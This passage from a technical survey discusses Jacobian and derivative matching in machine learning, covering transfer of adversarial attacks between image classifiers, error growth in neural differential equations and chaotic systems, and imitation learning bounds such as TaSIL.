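For L-infinity attacks, the signs of the gradient components matter more than the cosine between the gradients. Suppose classifiers A and B have loss gradients g_A = (4, −1) and g_B = (3, 4). Their cosine is +0.39, so an L2 attack on A should also raise B's loss. But an L-infinity attack on A raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount ε, which changes B's loss by (3 − 4)ε = −ε, a slight decrease. A measure of similarity should therefore use the same type of perturbation as the attack.

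Two of the studies above test transferred attacks using 20 or 100 steps of PGD. The last column shows the drop in accuracy under the transferred attack divided by the drop under a direct attack.

| Attacked network | Source of the attack | Clean accuracy | Transferred attack | Direct attack | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, ImageNet | Adversarial training | 77.78% | 63.59% | 54% | 60% |
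| JARN, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 93.9% | 76.7% | 15.5% | 22% |
| JARN, CIFAR-10 | Another JARN | 93.9% | 17.4% | 15.5% | 98% |
| JARN with single-step adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 84.8% | 63.0% | 46.7% | 57% |

An attack designed for one JARN was almost as effective against another that started from different random weights, so the two networks shared most of their weaknesses. Attacks designed for the adversarially trained network were much less effective against the JARN, even though both networks had image-like gradients. These attacks were more effective when the JARN was also trained on adversarial examples.

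One would expect this pattern if similar training produces similar gradient directions. But these tests measured how well attacks transferred without comparing the cosines, so they don't establish that gradient similarity was the reason. The ImageNet result also covers transfer in only one direction, from the adversarially trained network to the one with the gradient penalty. For longer attacks, the cosine at the original image may predict transfer poorly anyway, because both gradients can change direction along the way.

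### Searching for inputs that separate two models

Average similarity over ordinary images can miss the cases where two models differ most, so a stricter comparison searches for those cases. One method looks for metamers, different inputs that produce the same response in a model. If two models ignore the same changes, metamers for one should also be metamers for the other. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed images with identical logits, which makes them metamers for their network, but people see different objects in them.

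Two models with very similar gradients can have different metamers. In the small two-class model from the first section, the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ while the ReLU is off. Suppose a second model has margin 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5. At x = (1, −0.5), both margins are 1, both gradients have length 5, and the cosine between them is 0.96. The first model's margin is also 1 at (0.2, 0.1), so that input is a metamer of x for the first model's probabilities. The second model's margin there is −0.4, so it predicts the other class.

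The same idea works for small perturbations. For a perturbation δ, the squared change in a model's logits is approximately δᵀJᵀJδ, where J is its Jacobian. To compare models A and B, one can look for the directions in which the ratio

(δᵀJ_AᵀJ_Aδ) / (δᵀJ_BᵀJ_Bδ)

is largest and smallest. For two models, these directions are their principal distortions, the small changes that best reveal the difference in local sensitivity.

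Let A be the small model at x, and let B be a model whose Jacobian has the same Frobenius norm, √15, but stretches every direction equally. Although the norms match, A's logits change 1.32 times as much as B's along (0.53, 0.85) and only half as much along (0.85, −0.53). Perturbing both models along these two directions would reveal the difference. With real networks, one should first subtract the average row from each Jacobian, as in the previous section.

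## Matching derivatives in systems that run on their own outputs

A weather model predicts the atmosphere a short time ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. At every step, the model's Jacobian multiplies any error already in the state. Derivatives therefore affect the behaviour of such a system much more directly than they affect a classifier's labels, because a classifier's error on one image has no effect on its answer for the next.

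### How errors grow under iteration

Suppose the state is a single number and the model's derivative is constant. After 50 steps, an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 0.12 if the derivative is 1.1, but shrinks to about 0.000005 if the derivative is 0.9.

A model also makes a new error at each step. Take a system that rests at 0 and moves any nearby state x to 0.9x, and two models of it:

A(x) = 0.9x + 0.001

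B(x) = 1.1x + 0.001

At the resting state, both models have a one-step error of 0.001. But if they start there and run on their own outputs for 50 steps, A ends up at 0.01 and B at 1.16. One-step errors on data recorded at the resting state can't distinguish the two models, but their derivatives at that state can.

When the state contains several numbers, the product of the Jacobians along the trajectory multiplies a small initial error. Matching only the Jacobians' sizes isn't enough to match the error's growth, because that growth depends on whether each Jacobian stretches the error in the direction it points after the previous steps.

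### Neural differential equations

In a neural differential equation, a network F gives the rate at which the state changes, and a numerical solver turns this rate into a trajectory. Training usually compares short simulated trajectories, called rollouts, with true ones. Longer rollouts tend to give more stable models but need far more computation, because training has to differentiate through every solver step.

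Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, tried to get the same stability from short rollouts. They start from a standard bound. If the network's rate of change is wrong by at most d and its Lipschitz constant is L, the error in the state after time t is at most

(d/L)·(exp(Lt) − 1)

For d = 0.001 and t = 10, this is 22 if L is 1 and 0.29 if L is 0.5. The bound can be far larger than the actual error, because L doesn't depend on signs. Both F(x) = x and F(x) = −x have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but errors grow under the first and shrink under the second. Shrinking the network's Jacobian would also distort the motion the network is supposed to learn, so Janvier and colleagues penalise its distance from the true Jacobian instead.

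One of the two proposed penalties, the true-derivative penalty, requires the system's equations. It multiplies the true and learned Jacobians by ten random directions and penalises the squared differences between the results.

The finite-difference penalty requires only recorded trajectories. It estimates the true rate of change from successive states, then penalises how much the network's error changes between those states, relative to the distance between them. It therefore compares derivatives only along the recorded path, but a model's own errors can push it off that path.

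The tests covered an orbiting body (four numbers), a spinning rigid body (three numbers) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of a flame front, on a grid of 256 points. The test trajectories were much longer than the training ones, for example 100 seconds instead of 8 for the orbiting body. These are the mean squared errors over the test trajectories:

| Training | Orbiting body | Rigid body | Flame front |
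|---|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 14,100 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Longer rollouts | 0.017 | 1.62 | 2.91 |
| Short rollouts, true-derivative penalty | 0.010 | 0.179 | 850,000 |
| Short rollouts, finite-difference penalty | 264 | 0.152 | 3.59 |

The true-derivative penalty beat longer rollouts on the first two systems. On the orbiting body, the finite-difference penalty only delayed the divergence, from before step 4,000 to about step 7,000. A few trajectories accounted for most of the final error.

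On the rigid body, the finite-difference penalty has the lowest error in the table, but Janvier and colleagues judge it too restrictive. The penalty made the learned rate of change less accurate, and some trajectories collapsed. This failure probably doesn't show in the average error, because a collapsed trajectory's error is limited to about the size of the true state, while an exploding trajectory's error has no limit.

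The true-derivative penalty was hard to tune for the flame front. Janvier and colleagues explain that the equation's Jacobian is very large compared with a neural network's. Their solver, an explicit fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, may have made this worse. On their grid, the equation damps the finest ripples at a rate of about 25,000 per unit of time. Over one time step of 0.2, the exact damping factor is exp(z) with z ≈ −5,000, which is practically zero. The solver replaces exp(z) with

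1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6 + z⁴/24

which is more than 20 trillion. A network that copied the true Jacobian perfectly would therefore make the simulation explode. For long-run behaviour, the Jacobian that matters is that of the whole step, including the solver.

Longer rollouts and both penalties lowered the Jacobian error, but the size of the reduction didn't predict the long-run error well. On the flame front, longer rollouts lowered the Jacobian error by 0.0215 and the finite-difference penalty lowered it by only 0.0005, yet their long-run errors were similar. On all three systems, longer rollouts made the predicted rate of change slightly less accurate but its derivatives more accurate.

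### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so even an excellent model soon departs from the true trajectory. A fairer test compares long-run statistics, which are averages over a long trajectory that are the same for almost every starting point. Another compares Lyapunov exponents, the average exponential rates at which small differences grow or shrink. A system has one exponent per dimension.

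Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) used both tests in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* Their main example was the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection with Lyapunov exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. At a growth rate of 0.9, an error of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 770 of their time steps.

They trained three kinds of network on 10,000 points, fitting either the next state alone or the next state and its Jacobian. The table gives the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the model's states would have to move, on average, to reproduce the true distribution.

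| Network | Fitted to | Distance between distributions | Error in exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Values | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | Values and Jacobians | 0.68 | 0.012 |
| Residual | Values | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | Values and Jacobians | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| Fourier neural operator | Values | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier neural operator | Values and Jacobians | 1.31 | 0.051 |

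In a typical case, a model fitted to values alone had a nearly correct growth rate of 0.87, but its strongest contraction rate was −4.8 instead of −14.5. This is plausibly because Lorenz trajectories settle onto a very thin set of states. Values on that set contain little information about how quickly the system returns to it after a disturbance, whereas the Jacobian includes the directions that lead off it. This may not fully explain the error, because adding training data from before the trajectories settled didn't correct the statistics.

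Some of the improvement could also come from more accurate values. In Park and colleagues' hyperparameter searches, the best fully connected network had a relative error of 1.03% when fitted to values alone and 0.10% when also fitted to Jacobians, although they call the accuracy of the two kinds of model comparable. The residual networks are a better comparison because their best relative errors, 1.31% and 0.69%, differed by a factor of less than two, while the error in the exponents fell by a factor of about a thousand.

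Training with Jacobians also helped on a 127-dimensional version of the flame-front equation. The best model trained this way reproduced more than half of the first 64 exponents to within 10%, compared with two for the best model trained without Jacobians.

Longer rollouts recovered part of the same information. With 50 steps, the Lorenz networks' strongest contraction was about −10 or −11, closer to −14.5 than with one-step fitting. Over several steps, the Jacobians multiply earlier errors, so the training loss depends on the Jacobians even though it never compares them directly. Janvier and colleagues also found that longer rollouts reduce the Jacobian error.

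Park and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a learned model has the right long-run statistics. It relies on three conditions:

- The true system is uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that every small difference can be split into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, both at exponential rates that hold everywhere.
- With high probability, the model's values and Jacobians are both close to the true ones at every state along the model's own trajectory. A small average error on the training data doesn't guarantee this.
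- With high probability, the true trajectory that stays close to the model's has typical long-run statistics.

The first two conditions ensure that such a true trajectory exists, a property known as shadowing. The third is needed because some true trajectories have unusual statistics, and a model that stays close to one will have them too. This seems to have happened with one version of the plucked tent map, a one-dimensional system. The network trained with Jacobians learned the map and its slopes reasonably well, but its exponent was 0.50 instead of 0.32.

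The Lorenz system isn't uniformly hyperbolic, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the main experiment. The benefit of fitting Jacobians also varied between systems. In a four-dimensional system whose largest exponent is 4.00, the model fitted to values gave 4.14 and the model fitted to Jacobians gave 4.38, but the Jacobian-fitted model reproduced the two contracting exponents almost exactly.

### Imitating an expert controller

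A controller, or policy, receives the state of a machine and chooses an action, which changes the next state it receives. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions in the states the expert visited. A small mistake can take the machine to a state outside the training data, where the policy may make a larger mistake.

*TaSIL* (Taylor series imitation learning; Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also matches the expert's derivatives at those states. Matching first derivatives in this way is a form of Sobolev training. The paper contributes a bound on how far apart the learner's and expert's trajectories can move.

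The bound assumes that the expert's system has incremental input-to-state stability. Under the expert's control, trajectories from different starting points must converge. If a disturbance changes the expert's actions by at most u, the trajectory must move by at most γ(u), where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. This only needs to hold for disturbances below some fixed limit.

Pfrommer and colleagues treat the learner's mistakes as disturbances to the expert, so the gap between the two trajectories is at most γ of the largest mistake. But these mistakes occur at states the learner visits, whereas training measures mistakes at the expert's states. If the gap is at most G, the earlier bound for functions that nearly match at a point limits a mistake at the learner's state to

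a + bG + cG²

where a is the mismatch in actions at the expert's states, b is the mismatch in Jacobians there, and c depends on the curvature of the two policies.

For example, let γ(u) = 5u, a = 0.001 and c = 1. The gap then never exceeds any G that satisfies 5(0.001 + bG + G²) ≤ G. If b is 0.1, the smallest such G is about 0.011. If b is 0.3, the term 5bG alone is larger than G, so the argument gives a bound only if the actions match exactly.

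The number of derivatives the learner needs to match depends on γ. If γ(u) shrinks faster than u as u approaches zero, matching the actions is enough. If γ(u) is proportional to u^(1/r) for some r ≥ 1, matching derivatives up to order ⌊r⌋ is enough.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on a ten-dimensional system with γ(u) = 5u^ν. The theory guarantees success for ν above 1 when the learner matches only actions, above 1/2 when it also matches first derivatives, and above 1/3 when it matches second derivatives too. Performance began to deteriorate near these thresholds.

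The experiments also included simulated walking robots whose states contain between 17 and 376 numbers. Matching first derivatives greatly improved behaviour cloning on the difficult tasks. With this change, behaviour cloning performed nearly as well as or better than DAgger, which repeatedly collects the expert's actions in states the learner has reached, and DART, which collects data while disturbing the expert's actions. Finite-difference estimates of the derivatives worked about as well as exact ones. The experts were ReLU networks, so they lacked the continuous derivatives that the theorem assumes.

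### Where imitation fails

A stable expert doesn't guarantee small imitation errors when the learner has only recorded actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which the machine is exponentially stable both alone and under the expert's control. Even so, if the learned policy is smooth and uses only the current state, and any randomness in it is independent of that state, the worst-case error over H steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

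The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know how the machine will respond, as in this example with two possible machines:

| Machine | Next state | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5x + u | u = −0.8x |
| 2 | 0.5x − u | u = 0.8x |

When each expert controls its own machine, every step turns x into −0.3x, so the system is stable. If the experts are swapped, every step turns x into 1.3x, and errors grow exponentially. If x is zero in every demonstration, both experts always choose zero, so the learner can't tell which one it is copying.

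In this example, the learner could safely do nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues' full construction rules that out, because doing nothing would imitate the expert badly. The two results are compatible because TaSIL assumes that the learner has the expert's derivative at zero, −0.8 or 0.8, which would resolve the ambiguity.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine can be unstable without control, no algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential error in the worst case. But ordinary behaviour cloning is enough if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

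Developers can create that spread deliberately. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, add noise to the actions the machine carries out but record the action the expert intended. They also keep some demonstrations without noise. To first order, a gap δ between two trajectories changes according to

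next δ ≈ (A + BK)δ + Bu

where A and B are the machine's derivatives with respect to the state and the action, K is the expert's Jacobian, and u is the error or noise in the action. Noise therefore moves the machine furthest in the directions where action errors have the largest effect, and the recorded actions reveal the expert's response there. As in distillation with noisy inputs, the learner gets information about the Jacobian without computing it.

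The other remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them out before checking the state again. If the machine is stable without control, long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially, because the machine's own stability reduces them during each chunk.

TaSIL addresses only the shift in states that the learner's mistakes cause. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes a distributionally robust and safe version of TaSIL.

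### Why derivative matching suits these systems

In these systems, a correct derivative is available to copy from either the equations or an expert network. Image labels don't provide one, because the correct label is constant within a class and changes abruptly at the boundary between classes. A teacher network has derivatives, but they may be wrong. Human demonstrators provide actions but not derivatives, though finite differences can estimate them if the demonstrator also acts in nearby states.

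The states are also small. The Lorenz system has three state variables, so its Jacobian has nine entries, while a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 inputs. Park and colleagues warn that estimating the Jacobian can take too much computation in high-dimensional scientific problems.

The training data also cover the relevant states better than in image classification. A physical system often returns to the same region, and a stable expert keeps a robot near its demonstrated path. Unlike an image classifier under attack, the learner therefore stays close to points where its derivatives match, so the bound on its errors can be useful.

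Large language models also run on their own outputs. They predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and add it to the text they use to predict the next. Someone with access to a teacher model's weights can compute its derivatives, but human-written text doesn't supply any. If a model represents each token by 4,000 numbers, a passage of 1,000 tokens has four million inputs. Users can also write prompts unlike anything in the training data. Nothing guarantees that the effect of an early mistake will fade as the text continues.

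Language models have one advantage because their outputs are discrete. A small change in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so the next input stays the same. Simchowitz and colleagues note that, according to existing theory, imitation errors for discrete actions grow at most polynomially with the number of steps. Large robot policies, such as the vision-language-action models described earlier, can lack this protection because they may produce continuous movements. Their camera images also have far more dimensions than the states in these experiments.
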